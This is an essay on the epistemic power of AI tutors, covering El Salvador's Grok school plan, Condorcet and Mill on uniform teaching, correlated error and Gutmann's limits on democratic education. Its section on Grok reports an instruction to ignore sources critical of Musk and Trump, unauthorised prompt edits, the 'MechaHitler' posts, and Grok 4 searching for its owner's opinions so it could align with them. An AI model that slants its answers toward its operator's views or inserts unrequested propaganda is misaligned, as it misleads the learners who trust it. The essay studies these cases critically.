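# The power to shape beliefs when a few AI systems educate much of humanity

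## What epistemic power is, and how many people AI systems now teach

Epistemic power is the ability to influence what other people believe, know and think worth asking, and to help or hinder others in doing so. Parents, teachers, clergy, newspapers and broadcasters all have some of it, and governments have long fought over school curricula because of it. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language have become common. An AI tutor is one that explains, questions and gives feedback to a learner, whether a company sells it to schools or a pupil opens a general chatbot at home. A small number of companies train the models behind most AI tutors. This raises a worldwide version of a question that used to arise in individual countries over textbooks and radio stations: what happens to people's beliefs if one source, or a few similar ones,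 does much of the teaching?

Epistemic power is a term from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another. Archer and Cawston's *Celebrity Politics and Democratic Elitism* briefly defines it as the power to influence what people believe. It builds on a fuller account that Archer and colleagues published in 2020, which has two parts. The first is direct influence on what others believe, think or know, such as a teacher has over a class. The second is the ability to raise or lower the influence of third parties. A teacher who praises a pupil's mathematics makes the class more willing to believe that pupil, and a politician who convinces followers that a newspaper prints "fake news" reduces the newspaper's influence.

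On this account, epistemic power comes from several things, and the two most important here are credibility and attention. People sometimes trust a source more than its knowledge warrants, as when a distinguished chemist gives opinions on cancer treatment, and this excess trust gives the source excess power. Attention gives a source power even when people don't trust it. A source with a large audience can introduce an unfamiliar idea to those inclined to accept it, direct its audience to other sources, and affect which questions seem important.

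Most of this carries over to AI tutors. A tutor's explanation of the French Revolution may shape a pupil's beliefs about it, its list of recommended historians promotes some and omits others, and its suggestion of what to study next sets an agenda. A tutor installed by a ministry also has the school's authority behind it. A pupil who has seen it get the algebra right fifty times may trust it on history too. However, the account treats epistemic power as something a person has. An AI tutor can influence belief, but the people who decide what it tells pupils have the power to direct that influence. Those people work in several organisations, as the next pages explain.

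Arguments about AI and belief often confuse four things. Reach is the number of people a source gets to. Influence on belief is how much the source changes what they would otherwise have thought. Control over content is the ability to decide what the source tells them, and intent is the wish to use that control for some end. Any of these can occur without the others. A ministry can hand out a million accounts that hardly anyone opens. A model can shift opinions through a latent bias, a slant in its ordinary answers that no user asked for and that perhaps nobody at the company chose. A company may be able to rewrite its tutor's instructions in an afternoon but have no desire to do so.

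Reach, influence, control and intent also require different evidence. User counts are evidence only of reach. Measuring influence requires experiments, while contracts and technical access show who has control. Intent is the hardest to establish. It can also change the fastest, because a government, owner or pressure group can take over a source for its own ends ("capture") while the source's audience stays the same.

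### How an AI tutor produces an answer

An AI tutor generates its answer about the French Revolution rather than reading out a stored page. Several stages produce that answer, and a single decision at any of these stages, or control points, can change what every pupil using the system hears.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Engineers first train it on an enormous collection of books, websites and other writing. At each position, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the piece that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that piece, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one hundredth. The software then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty,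 and repeats this over trillions of words. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, as well as the balance of opinion in the collection, because a claim that most of the writing treats as settled becomes a likely continuation. The provider, the organisation that trains or operates the model, decides what goes into the collection.

A model with only this training makes a poor teacher, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. So the provider trains it further to give answers that people prefer. In one common method, human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice. Under the usual formula, a gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer. The provider then adjusts the main model to produce answers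 that score well. Providers can also replace many of the raters with an AI model that judges answers against written principles. Somebody still has to write those principles or the raters' guidelines, and on a contested question these texts largely determine whether a good answer takes a side, sets out several views or declines to discuss it.

When a pupil types a question into an AI tutor, the model receives operating instructions ahead of the question, which the pupil usually can't see. For example, it may be instructed to give hints before solutions, keep to eighth-grade mathematics, or avoid a certain topic. Many tutors also search a store of documents or the web for passages that match the question and add them to the model's input, so that the answer can follow an approved textbook rather than the model's general training. The curriculum strongly influences what pupils ask about in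 the first place, and exams reinforce that influence.

| Control point | Who usually decides | When a change reaches pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text | The provider | With a new model, often after months |
| Further training towards preferred answers | The provider | With a new version, after weeks or months |
| Operating instructions | The provider, the company that sells the school product, or a ministry through its contract | In the next conversation |
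| Retrieved material | Whoever fills the document store or runs the search engine | With the next question |
| Curriculum | A ministry, local authority or school | Usually after years |

A ministry's curriculum applies only in its own country, whereas a provider's choice in training affects every product that runs on the model, in every country. That includes products that other companies sell under their own names.

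The author and publisher of a textbook fix its words once, and any official, parent or journalist can read the same pages as the pupils. The publisher can't correct the text until the next edition, but a teacher can skip a chapter or tell the class that the book is wrong, and the pupils hear one another's doubts. An AI tutor composes its answer on the spot, and partly by chance, because the software picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Two pupils who type the same question can get different explanations. Nobody can read in advance everything that the tutor will tell a class, and nobody but the pupil sees the conversation afterwards unless the school or the provider keeps the logs and someone reads them.

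The pupil with the AI tutor is better off in one respect, because an AI tutor can usually give the other side of an argument when asked and a textbook cannot. This is called steerability, meaning how far a user, teacher or school can change the viewpoint from which an AI system answers. It gives the pupil, too, a little control over content, but only within limits that others have set and only if the pupil thinks to ask.

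### Accounts, pupils and hours

In its "DevDay 2026 Recap" of September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one person in seven. That was up from 900 million in late February, according to the CTV News article *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, which added that the company had reportedly expected to pass 1 billion sooner but met stronger competition.

These figures measure reach, and only loosely. A weekly user is anyone who used the system at least once that week, so a pupil who works through algebra every evening counts the same as an adult who asked for a recipe.

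The time people spend with a source is probably a better guide to its influence on belief than the number of people who use it. The useful measure is attention share, the fraction of people's learning or news time that goes to one source. In *Accelerating the next phase of AI*, published when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as much total time in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app, and also four times as much as in all other AI apps combined. Both can be true only if the next largest app accounts for nearly all of the rest, so the figures must be rough. Taken at face value, the second would give ChatGPT about 80% of the time people spend in AI apps. That is a striking concentration, but within a small total that leaves out lessons, books, television and conversation, where most learning still happens.

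News about AI in schools is mostly about access. Google opened Gemini, its AI system, to school pupils of all ages in August 2026. OpenAI offers its tools to whole national education systems through a programme called Education for Countries. Participants include Estonia, which also has its own national programme. Such decisions can help us estimate how many pupils could use an AI tutor, but not how many do, since some hardly use the one they have.

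The available counts of pupils reached are far smaller. Since 2025, a programme in Peru's public schools, with Anthropic among its partners, has brought an AI mathematics tutor and a career coach to about 4,500 pupils in 85 Lima schools, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026). That is an average of about 53 pupils per school.

Figures for AI supplied through schools leave out pupils who use a chatbot on their own, so the evidence on them comes from surveys. The Pew Research Center found that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork by the autumn of 2024, twice the share a year earlier. That figure is two years old and almost certainly too low now. It also includes anyone who had ever used ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a pupil who used it for one essay counts the same as one who used it every day.

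A made-up example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a pupil has 900 hours of lessons a year and also spends half an hour a week with an AI tutor over 40 school weeks. That comes to 20 hours, an attention share of about 2%. Another pupil at the same school uses the tutor for two hours every school day, or around 380 hours a year, an attention share of 30%. Both pupils count equally in a tally of accounts or of pupils reached.

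### El Salvador

El Salvador plans to use a single AI tutor in public schools across the country. On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced an agreement with President Nayib Bukele's government to bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools and over one million pupils within two years. The company and the government would jointly develop tutoring that follows the curriculum and adapts to each pupil's pace. The Associated Press, in *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025), mentioned the deal alongside an earlier Bukele technology project, the adoption of bitcoin as legal tender in 2021. If the plan goes ahead, one company will control how the tutor is trained and one ministry will control the curriculum it follows in nearly every public school in the country.

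The plan added to a school reform that was already under way. The reform began in ten schools in 2024, according to *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026). A larger pilot followed in 171 public schools. Bukele said it ran for a little over a year, as reported in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026), so it would have started around the middle of 2025, some months before the xAI agreement. The reform combines ordinary lessons with a digital platform, on which an AI tutor sets exercises, answers questions, repeats explanations and adjusts the work to the pupil's level.

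In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from the pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test that lets schools compare themselves with national averages. Their results in reading, mathematics and science were comparable with the German and Swedish averages in the 2022 round of PISA. Diario La Página's *Banco Mundial resalta avances educativos de El Salvador* (2026) dates the test to July rather than June.

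*Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that on 30 August 2026 Musk posted that Grok was providing schooling in El Salvador, and Bukele replied that there would be great news on this in a week. The pilot results came out within the week, so readers could easily credit them to Grok.

But the published evidence does not establish which tutor the tested pupils used. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026), from the news site El Salvador in English, lists three partners in developing the AI tools: Grok, Kira Learning and a supplier called I Hate Flying Bugs. It does not match them to schools. It is also unclear when AI tutors reached the pilot classrooms. In November 2025, with the pilot already running, the education ministry was presenting AI as a core part of its model for 2026, according to El Salvador Info's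 *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*. Unless some schools had Grok before the agreement, pupils can have used it for at most six or seven months before the test, and some may never have used it.

It is also unclear whether the AI tutors produced these results. In posts quoted by Carranza (2026), in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*, Bukele wrote that the government never claimed the results represented the national average. The 171 schools were not a representative sample, because they were selected for having basic infrastructure, internet connections and school communities willing to take part. The pilot also provided teacher training and other support. El Salvador in English (2026) mentions a reported rise in teacher attendance, which could raise test scores on its own.

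The size of the gap is itself a reason for caution. *El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (El Salvador in English, 2026) gives the country's national reading score as 366, up two points since 2022. Germany's reading average in 2022 was 480, so the pilot pupils were roughly 100 points ahead of their own country. On the PISA scale that is about one standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. School programmes that raise results by a quarter of that in a year are doing very well, so a good part of the gap probably existed before the pilot began. To find out what the tutors added, the ministry would have to randomly assign schools to receive the whole package with or without the AI tutor, and then test both groups.

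By September 2026 the programme had spread to more than 1,000 schools, Carranza reported, and Bukele wants it in the whole public system within 18 months, by early 2028. Some of the money comes from the World Bank (2026), which on 31 March 2026 approved a US$501 million loan for a government programme that covers grades 2 to 11 and runs until 2031. Payments depend on progress in learning, effective use of technology and stronger institutions. The announcement mentions AI but doesn't name a tutor, so it isn't evidence that Grok will be the tutor used.

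The targets also differ. The xAI agreement has a target of over a million pupils, while Estrategia & Negocios reports that the World Bank-backed reform aims to benefit about 500,000. xAI's own figures imply around 200 pupils per school, so if the 1,000 schools where the programme now operates are of average size, they have about 200,000 pupils enrolled. The number who regularly learn from an AI tutor is presumably lower, and the number who learn from Grok could be much lower still.

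### The distance to a single teacher

Even if xAI reaches its target of a million students, it will teach fewer than one in a thousand of the world's schoolchildren. No AI system is close to being the single teacher in formal schooling today, and the country with the boldest plan for one has at least three partners working on its tools.

Outside school, one provider already reaches about a seventh of humanity each week and, by its own rough figures, accounts for most of the time people spend in AI apps. Its attention share is still low because AI makes up a small part of most people's learning. For the light user in the example above, who spends 2% of learning time with AI, a provider with 80% of that time would have an attention share of 1.6%. If everyone came to resemble the heavy user, at 30%, the same provider's share would be 24%, even if it won no customers from its rivals. Schools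 might divide their business among more suppliers than the public does, which would lower the figure. But two school products with different names can run on the same model, so counting products can make control look more dispersed than it is.

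## The case that a single dominant teacher is dangerous

Some people fear that the growth of AI tutors could lead to a single dominant AI teacher. Their argument is more than two centuries old and was first made about governments.

### Condorcet and Mill on state education

In 1791, during the French Revolution, the mathematician and politician Nicolas de Condorcet argued in *Cinq mémoires sur l'instruction publique* that the state should provide schooling for everyone. He reasoned that a man who can't do arithmetic depends on a neighbour who can, so equal rights mean little without instruction. But he denied that public authorities had any right to teach opinions as truths. They could decide which subjects schools covered and make sure the teaching happened, but the choice of teachers, books and methods should follow the judgement of educated people, whose ideas would usually be more advanced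 than the government's. Schools should teach even the constitution only as a fact about the law in force, not as something to revere.

Condorcet wrote that someone who gets his opinions from his schooling is a slave who doesn't feel his chains, because he thinks he is following his own reason. He anticipated the objection that children would otherwise get their opinions from their families and be no freer. He answered that the danger comes from uniformity and disappears when opinions vary, as they do between families. A child who learns an error from his family soon meets people who believe something else, which warns him to look again, but he gets no such warning if the state has taught everyone the same error.

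He also expected errors to last if everyone was taught them. If a government taught its own laws as doctrine, people would obey its mistakes for centuries, and he thought England's reverence for its constitution was already an example. He distrusted teaching bodies that choose their own members, whether monks or universities. He thought they would protect the opinions that served their power, and that even honest ones would cling to an admired founder's system. That warning applies to private AI providers as much as to government ministries.

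In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill called general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". The mould would suit whoever held power, whether monarchs, priests or a democratic majority. He thought a more efficient system would do more harm because it would have a firmer hold on the mind. So evidence that AI tutors teach well would not have reassured Mill about a single dominant one.

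Mill did want the state to require an education for every child, help poor parents with the fees and examine all children every year. A state school could exist as "one among many competing experiments". To keep the state from using the examinations to influence opinion, he would have confined them to facts and science. On religion or politics, pupils would have to know who holds a view and on what grounds, but would not have to say whether it is true.

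Mill allowed an exception for a society that could not or would not provide schools without its government. Some places today have so few teachers that, without an AI tutor, students would realistically get very little teaching, and it isn't obvious whether his exception would cover them. *John Stuart Mill on Freedom, Education, and Social Reform* finds his individualism less rigid than its reputation suggests and advises caution in drawing lessons for education from it.

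### Three routes to harm

Some recent writers fear that people in power could deliberately use AI tutors to control what pupils believe. Truthout's *Educational AI Risks Becoming an Authoritarian Vehicle for Thought Control*, a 2025 essay by a postdoctoral researcher at the California State Universities, imagines a pupil in 2030 who asks an AI tutor about critical race theory, a body of academic work on racism in law and institutions. The tutor refuses to answer and, when pressed, calls the theory a dangerous Marxist ideology. Earlier totalitarian governments needed a long chain of people to carry out their orders, and teachers could refuse. The essay argues that with AI tutors, a few engineers could deploy an update that reaches millions of pupils.

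Others fear a slant that the developers never noticed. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of African and Asian people in Wehrmacht uniforms when asked for a German soldier of about 1943. Google said it had "missed the mark". In *Did Google's Gemini Just Give Us a Glimpse of Education's Orwellian Future?*, Hess, an executive editor of Education Next, also repeats a journalist's finding that Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having many. This could have happened without anyone at Google wanting smaller families. Hess worries that developers will become "accidental arbiters" of what students learn. Hess writes from the right, and the Truthout essay, written from the left, warns of the opposite slant but describes nearly the same mechanism.

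A slant can go unnoticed because nobody has checked for it. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), which presents a tool for giving psychological questionnaires to language models, warned that millions of children were learning from AI tutors whose values had not been measured.

A single dominant teacher can mislead people through honest error, without bias or any intent to deceive. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) takes up a warning from Messeri and Crockett about scientific research. If scientists everywhere adopt the same AI tools, they may come to favour quantitative methods that are easy to apply to many problems, and lose the local detail that understanding requires. The range of methods narrows even though none appears to be forbidden. Similarly, an AI history tutor might explain every revolution by the price of bread because the surviving records contain bread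 prices. The theory would be respectable, but hardly any of the tutor's pupils would learn that there are others.

Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. A few AI systems will reach most learners.
2. Those systems influence what learners believe.
3. Few people control what the systems tell them.
4. The systems make the same errors.
5. The resulting beliefs are hard to correct.

Some routes to harm don't need all five conditions. Deliberate propaganda requires that a few people control the systems, but honest mistakes can spread without that. If companies can't steer their models with any precision, there is less reason to fear propaganda, but the models could still teach many people the same mistake.

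### Whether a few systems will reach most learners and influence them

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) observe in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that most people who use AI chatbots use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. An update to one of these could therefore push the beliefs of a large population in one direction. But a system can reach many people while taking up only a small share of their attention, and new suppliers may divide the market further. The premise that a few systems will dominate education is a forecast, which can be tested against data on how many hours pupils spend with them and on competition between providers.

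Personalisation also complicates Condorcet's objection. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google write that a highly personalised system could isolate each user in an "epistemic silo", away from unfamiliar views. A single provider might then produce millions of private curricula instead of one doctrine. That would be a different harm, but it would weaken Condorcet's objection only if the tailored answers differed in substance. If a tutor explains bread prices through football to one pupil and through cookery to another, both may still be learning the same theory.

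AI systems could shape beliefs partly by changing how people look things up. Hess points out that a search engine usually returns several results, which leaves room for judgement and contradiction, whereas an AI system gives one synthesised answer. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes this as a move from comparing sources to consulting an "oracle". It cites older automation research showing that people tend to accept a machine's confident recommendations and check less, especially when they are short of time, as pupils with homework due often are.

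Guingrich and colleagues call the resulting process belief offloading. It occurs when a person adopts a belief because of what the AI system said, reasons or acts on it, and later continues to hold it in other situations. Their example is a student who asks for an outline of Kant's ethics, gets a polished account and gradually comes to endorse the theory without weighing it. The new belief may then affect the student's related beliefs. It may also spread to other people, so the system could influence even those who never use it, through friends who do.

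We can't learn from a definition how often this happens, and Guingrich and colleagues say that the size and direction of the effects are still unsettled. People hold on to existing beliefs even against good evidence, and a teenager's politics probably owe more to family and friends than to a homework tool. But pupils have no firm views about most of what school teaches, and few twelve-year-olds already have an opinion on the causes of the First World War. Experiments on persuasion by AI systems, and studies of what happened when governments rewrote their curricula, measure these effects directly.

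### Control over Grok in 2025

Grok is a well-documented example of the premise about control. It answers questions publicly on the social network X, so outsiders could see what it wrote as xAI changed its operating instructions in 2025.

In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) describes the main incidents. In February, users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added it without Musk's involvement, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.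 xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions from then on and to monitor its answers around the clock.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported.

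The order of events makes that line look like the cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI instead blamed a separate software update late on 7 July, which had brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. In either case, a short piece of text changed Grok's answers across X within days at most, without anyone retraining the model.

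The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more controlled test by the newspaper. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different instructions xAI had used over time. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the mid-May instructions, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July instructions, it answered that the data linked the left with more violent incidents. Between those dates, Musk had complained publicly that Grok was "parroting legacy media". A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, much like those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

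Sometimes Grok's new answer closely matched what its owner, Elon Musk, wanted. Grok first gave one user "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would fix that by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his favourite concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

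The best objection is that this control is clumsy. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's view that this showed the limits of what Musk could do. The Hitler posts humiliated xAI, which had to take the chatbot offline for a time. An owner with a doctrine to teach would need much more precise control, and would perhaps have to change the model's training as well as its instructions.

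Publicity also limited the damage from Grok's strange answers, which X users saw and shared within hours. A pupil's conversation with a school tutor is private, and a slightly slanted account of a strike or a border dispute attracts much less notice than praise for Hitler. The tutor planned for El Salvador's schools may well run on different instructions from the chatbot on X. xAI's announcement of the plan describes the country's teachers as "collaborative partners", and a teacher who sees a bad answer can point it out to the class. Truthout's essay warns that schools may cut these teachers to save money.

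If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 also drew on its owner's views without anyone instructing it to. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. The company treated the behaviour as a fault and added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis.

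### The arithmetic of correlated error

Marchal and colleagues warn that if most people rely on AI systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, the systems may converge on the same ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar output is a problem only when it reduces the range of views that people encounter. Every tutor can give the same value for the speed of light without harm, but sameness does harm when the shared answer is wrong, or when a question has several defensible answers and pupils hear only one.

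A small calculation shows how much it matters whether sources err together, which statisticians call correlated error. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being wrong on a given question, equal numbers of pupils use each source, and each pupil uses only one source and believes it. The expected share of pupils who learn the wrong answer is then 10%, however many sources there are.

Having more independent sources lowers the chance that most pupils are wrong at once. Assume that each source is wrong on 10% of questions and teaches an equal share of pupils. With one source, the chance is 10%, because all pupils are right or wrong together. With three, at least two must be wrong on the same question. The chance is 2.7% for exactly two (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and 0.1% for all three, or 2.8% in total. With 101, at least 51 must be wrong together, and the chance is about 1 in 10²⁴.

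Now suppose the three sources are less independent than they look. On 80% of questions they are either all right or all wrong, perhaps because they learned from the same web pages. On the other 20% they err independently. The chance that most pupils are wrong becomes 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.8%, or about 8.6%, which is only slightly lower than the 10% chance with a single source.

We can use the same assumptions to quantify Condorcet's point about warnings. When a pupil's source is wrong, some classmate still has the correct answer if at least one of the other sources is right. With three independent sources, the other two are both wrong only 1% of the time, so the chance that at least one is right is 99%. If the sources share errors on 80% of questions, that chance drops to 0.2 × 99%, or about 20%.

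| Sources | Expected share of pupils who are wrong | Chance that most pupils are wrong | Chance that a pupil who is wrong could learn better from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Three, sharing errors on 80% of questions | 10% | 8.6% | 20% |
| Three, independent | 10% | 2.8% | 99% |
| 101, independent | 10% | Practically zero | Practically 100% |

These results assume that all sources are equally accurate and teach equal numbers of pupils. Equal accuracy may be the weakest assumption. A single, well-funded tutor that was wrong on 2% of questions would give both a lower error rate for the average pupil and a lower chance that most pupils are wrong than three independent tutors that were each wrong on 10%. Equal size matters because once one source teaches more than half of the pupils, the chance that most pupils are wrong goes back to 10%, no matter how many small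 rivals remain.

Variety would also make pupils disagree about matters of fact more often. If three independent sources are each wrong on 10% of questions, at least one of them is wrong on about 27%. A society can find and correct scattered errors more easily than shared ones, but a scattered error can still cause a pupil to fail an exam.

The model leaves out most of what happens in a school, where teachers correct mistakes, pupils argue with one another, and nobody believes everything a tutor says. It assumes every question has one right answer, so it doesn't apply to the religious and political questions that worried Mill most. It also assumes errors are accidental. Someone who sets out to mislead pupils can choose which question to mislead them on, and the danger then depends on how many separate organisations that person would have to take over.

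To measure whether real AI systems behave more like the independent sources or the correlated ones, researchers can give different models the same questions and count how often they make the same mistakes. The results should be compared with the human teaching that AI would replace. Textbook authors copy from one another, and teachers in one country often train from the same books, so human sources were never fully independent.

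### Whether the errors would be hard to undo

Everything described so far could also be true of a temporary mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't show that harm would be permanent, and that anyone who predicts such harm needs to explain why the available means of correction would fail. A central system can even be easier to correct than a scattered one. xAI removed an offensive instruction within days, while a textbook's mistakes stay in print until the next edition.

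Condorcet attributes the failure to people having no reason to look for an error they all share. He also feared that teaching bodies might slow the spread of truth long enough to fasten new chains before anyone felt their weight. Truthout's essay gives a more practical reason. Once schools have rebuilt their lessons around AI and let teachers go, reversing the decision means recruiting and training a new teaching workforce.

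Correcting the tutor also doesn't correct the pupils it has already taught. A provider can replace a wrong answer overnight, but a pupil who has learned it and moved on to another topic will probably never ask again. And a quick repair requires somebody to notice the error and somebody in charge who wants to fix it. An honest mistake is most likely to go uncorrected because nobody notices it. A government that has captured a tutor knows what it is teaching, so outsiders who object would need some way to force a change. Over a long period, either failure could turn into lock-in, in which a belief persists because the means of correcting it have weakened.

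## The case for a common teacher under public control

Condorcet and Mill thought uniform teaching was dangerous whoever controlled it. Others think a society needs some shared teaching and that what matters is who governs it. For them, the problem with a dominant AI tutor would be that it answered to a company's owners. They think a common tutor could do a lot of good if it answered to the public and the public accepted some limits on its control over the tutor.

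### Common knowledge

In *Education and Sociology* (1922), Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, argued that a society can exist only if its members are sufficiently alike, and that schools produce much of this likeness. He thought schools must also produce some diversity, because people do different jobs. He expected a jumble of conflicting beliefs if the state left teaching entirely to private individuals.

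Durkheim thought society makes people capable of freedom, because we get morality, science and language from living with others and would be mere animals without them. Condorcet had instead seen a slave who can't feel his chains. But Durkheim also limited what the state could do. He thought it should supervise private schools without abolishing them, since individuals innovate more readily than governments. It should also maintain the beliefs that a society already shares, such as respect for reason, science and democratic morality, and not invent new ones. By that standard, a ministry could have its AI tutor defend scientific reasoning, but couldn't use it to create agreement on a question that divides the country.

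E. D. Hirsch, an American professor of English, came to a similar view through a reading experiment in the 1970s. According to *The Common Good* in The American Scholar, Black students at a community college in Richmond, Virginia, read as well as students at the elite University of Virginia when the text was about roommates or traffic. The community college students fell far behind when it was about Robert E. Lee's surrender to Ulysses S. Grant in the American Civil War. Hirsch concluded that reading well depends on knowing what the writer assumes readers know, and he has campaigned for a common curriculum ever since. Glazer (2010), in *Equal Knowledge*, saw this campaign as mainly an attempt to strengthen democracy and make Americans more equal.

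Hirsch also wants people of different origins and religions to "meet as equals on common ground", as quoted in City Journal's *Educating Patriots*. Philanthropy Daily reports that he wants respected, nonpolitical organisations to work out the content, which leaves open who would choose them. His experiment is good evidence that background knowledge matters, but it doesn't show that everyone should get that knowledge from the same teacher, since ten different tutors could all cover Lee's surrender.

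Some agreement is the result of good teaching. If thirty pupils start with several theories of why it gets colder in winter and all come to understand that the cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, their teacher has done well. Schrag (2001), in *Political Theory and the Teaching of Creationism*, recalls that the American philosopher John Dewey wanted pupils to leave school with "a marked distaste" for conclusions that conflict with scientific methods. An AI tutor might help with this, and in some experiments conversations with AI systems have reduced people's false beliefs. But Dewey cared about how pupils reached their conclusions, so he would not have been satisfied with a class that memorised the tutor's answers.

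### A good tutor for every child

Sal Khan, founder of the non-profit Khan Academy, argues for AI tutors on grounds of equality. In 2023 he predicted that AI would give every student on the planet a personal tutor. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he writes that families with time and money will always find elite tutoring, so schools that ban AI would withhold it from the pupils with the fewest alternatives.

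British ministers make the same case. The UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* (2026) reports that only a quarter of disadvantaged pupils in England achieve a grade 5 or above in English and maths at GCSE, the exams pupils take at about 16, compared with over half of their peers. Private tutoring can cost thousands of pounds a year. The government plans to make AI tutoring tools available to schools by the end of 2027. Its figure of 450,000 is an estimate of how many pupils the tools could support, not how many will use them. It is the number of children on free school meals in three year groups, according to Schools Week's *Ministers to trial AI tutoring in England's schools*.

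Early experience with AI tutors has been disappointing. In WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Sal Khan says the organisation's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was "a non-event" for many students because they hardly used it. The article also describes a 2025 study of Khan Academy's practice exercises from before Khanmigo. Classes that used them progressed slightly faster, but lower-performing students gained little or nothing. If AI tutors follow that pattern, giving everyone the same tutor could widen the gap between strong and weak pupils. Human supervision may help. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports two randomised trials in which AI improved results as part of live, chat-based maths tutoring. In one, a human tutor reviewed the AI system's replies.

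Even if the tutors work, equality only requires that every child have a good one, not the same one. According to *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, the British government has invited several companies to bid, and each must show how its product will benefit disadvantaged pupils. A single tutor would have one further advantage in that rich schools couldn't buy a better one, but they could still buy more human teaching to go with it.

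### Gutmann's two limits

In *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993), Amy Gutmann, a political theorist at Princeton, restates the theory of her 1987 book *Democratic Education*. She denies that parents, experts or the state should have exclusive authority over schooling. She argues that citizens should decide together what to pass on to the next generation, a process she calls "conscious social reproduction". They are free to change their society as they do so, and they may make mistakes.

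They may not, however, make it impossible for their children to decide in turn. Sherry (1988), in *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society*, a review of the book, explains that Gutmann derives her limits from democracy itself. In a democracy adults are able to share in ruling and continue to be able to, so today's majority can't use the schools to take that ability away from future citizens. This gives two limits:

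- **Non-repression** forbids the state, or any group within it, to use education to restrict rational thought about different ways of life and kinds of society. It also requires schools to teach pupils to reason about them, which includes teaching virtues such as honesty and toleration.
- **Non-discrimination** forbids excluding any child who can be educated from an education good enough for taking part in democratic politics. Race, sex, religion and the parents' lack of interest are no excuse.

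Gutmann would let majorities choose textbooks and decide whether to require sex education, but not arbitrarily ban books from school libraries. An AI tutor works as both a textbook and a library. A ministry that keeps a subject out of the tutor's lessons is doing something like choosing a textbook, since every curriculum omits things. If it also tells the tutor to refuse pupils' questions about that subject, it is closer to removing books from the library.

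The verdict also depends on the subject. The American Humanist Association imagines a community that believes sexual health, evolution and comparative religion are the work of Satan, and votes to remove all three from its schools. Removing comparative religion looks like plain repression, because the subject is the study of different ways of life. Gutmann expects biology teachers to resist pressure to replace evolution with creationism. She leaves sex education to the majority, so the community could probably drop it from lessons, but having the tutor refuse to tell a sixteen-year-old how contraception works would be much harder to justify.

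Non-discrimination can rule out an order that non-repression would allow. A ministry that removed sex education only from girls' schools would violate non-discrimination if the girls then knew too little to take part in public life as equals. An order that covers everyone can also harm pupils unequally, because some have books and well-informed parents at home and others have only the tutor. Gutmann tolerates some inequality, as long as the worst-off pupils still learn enough to take part in politics.

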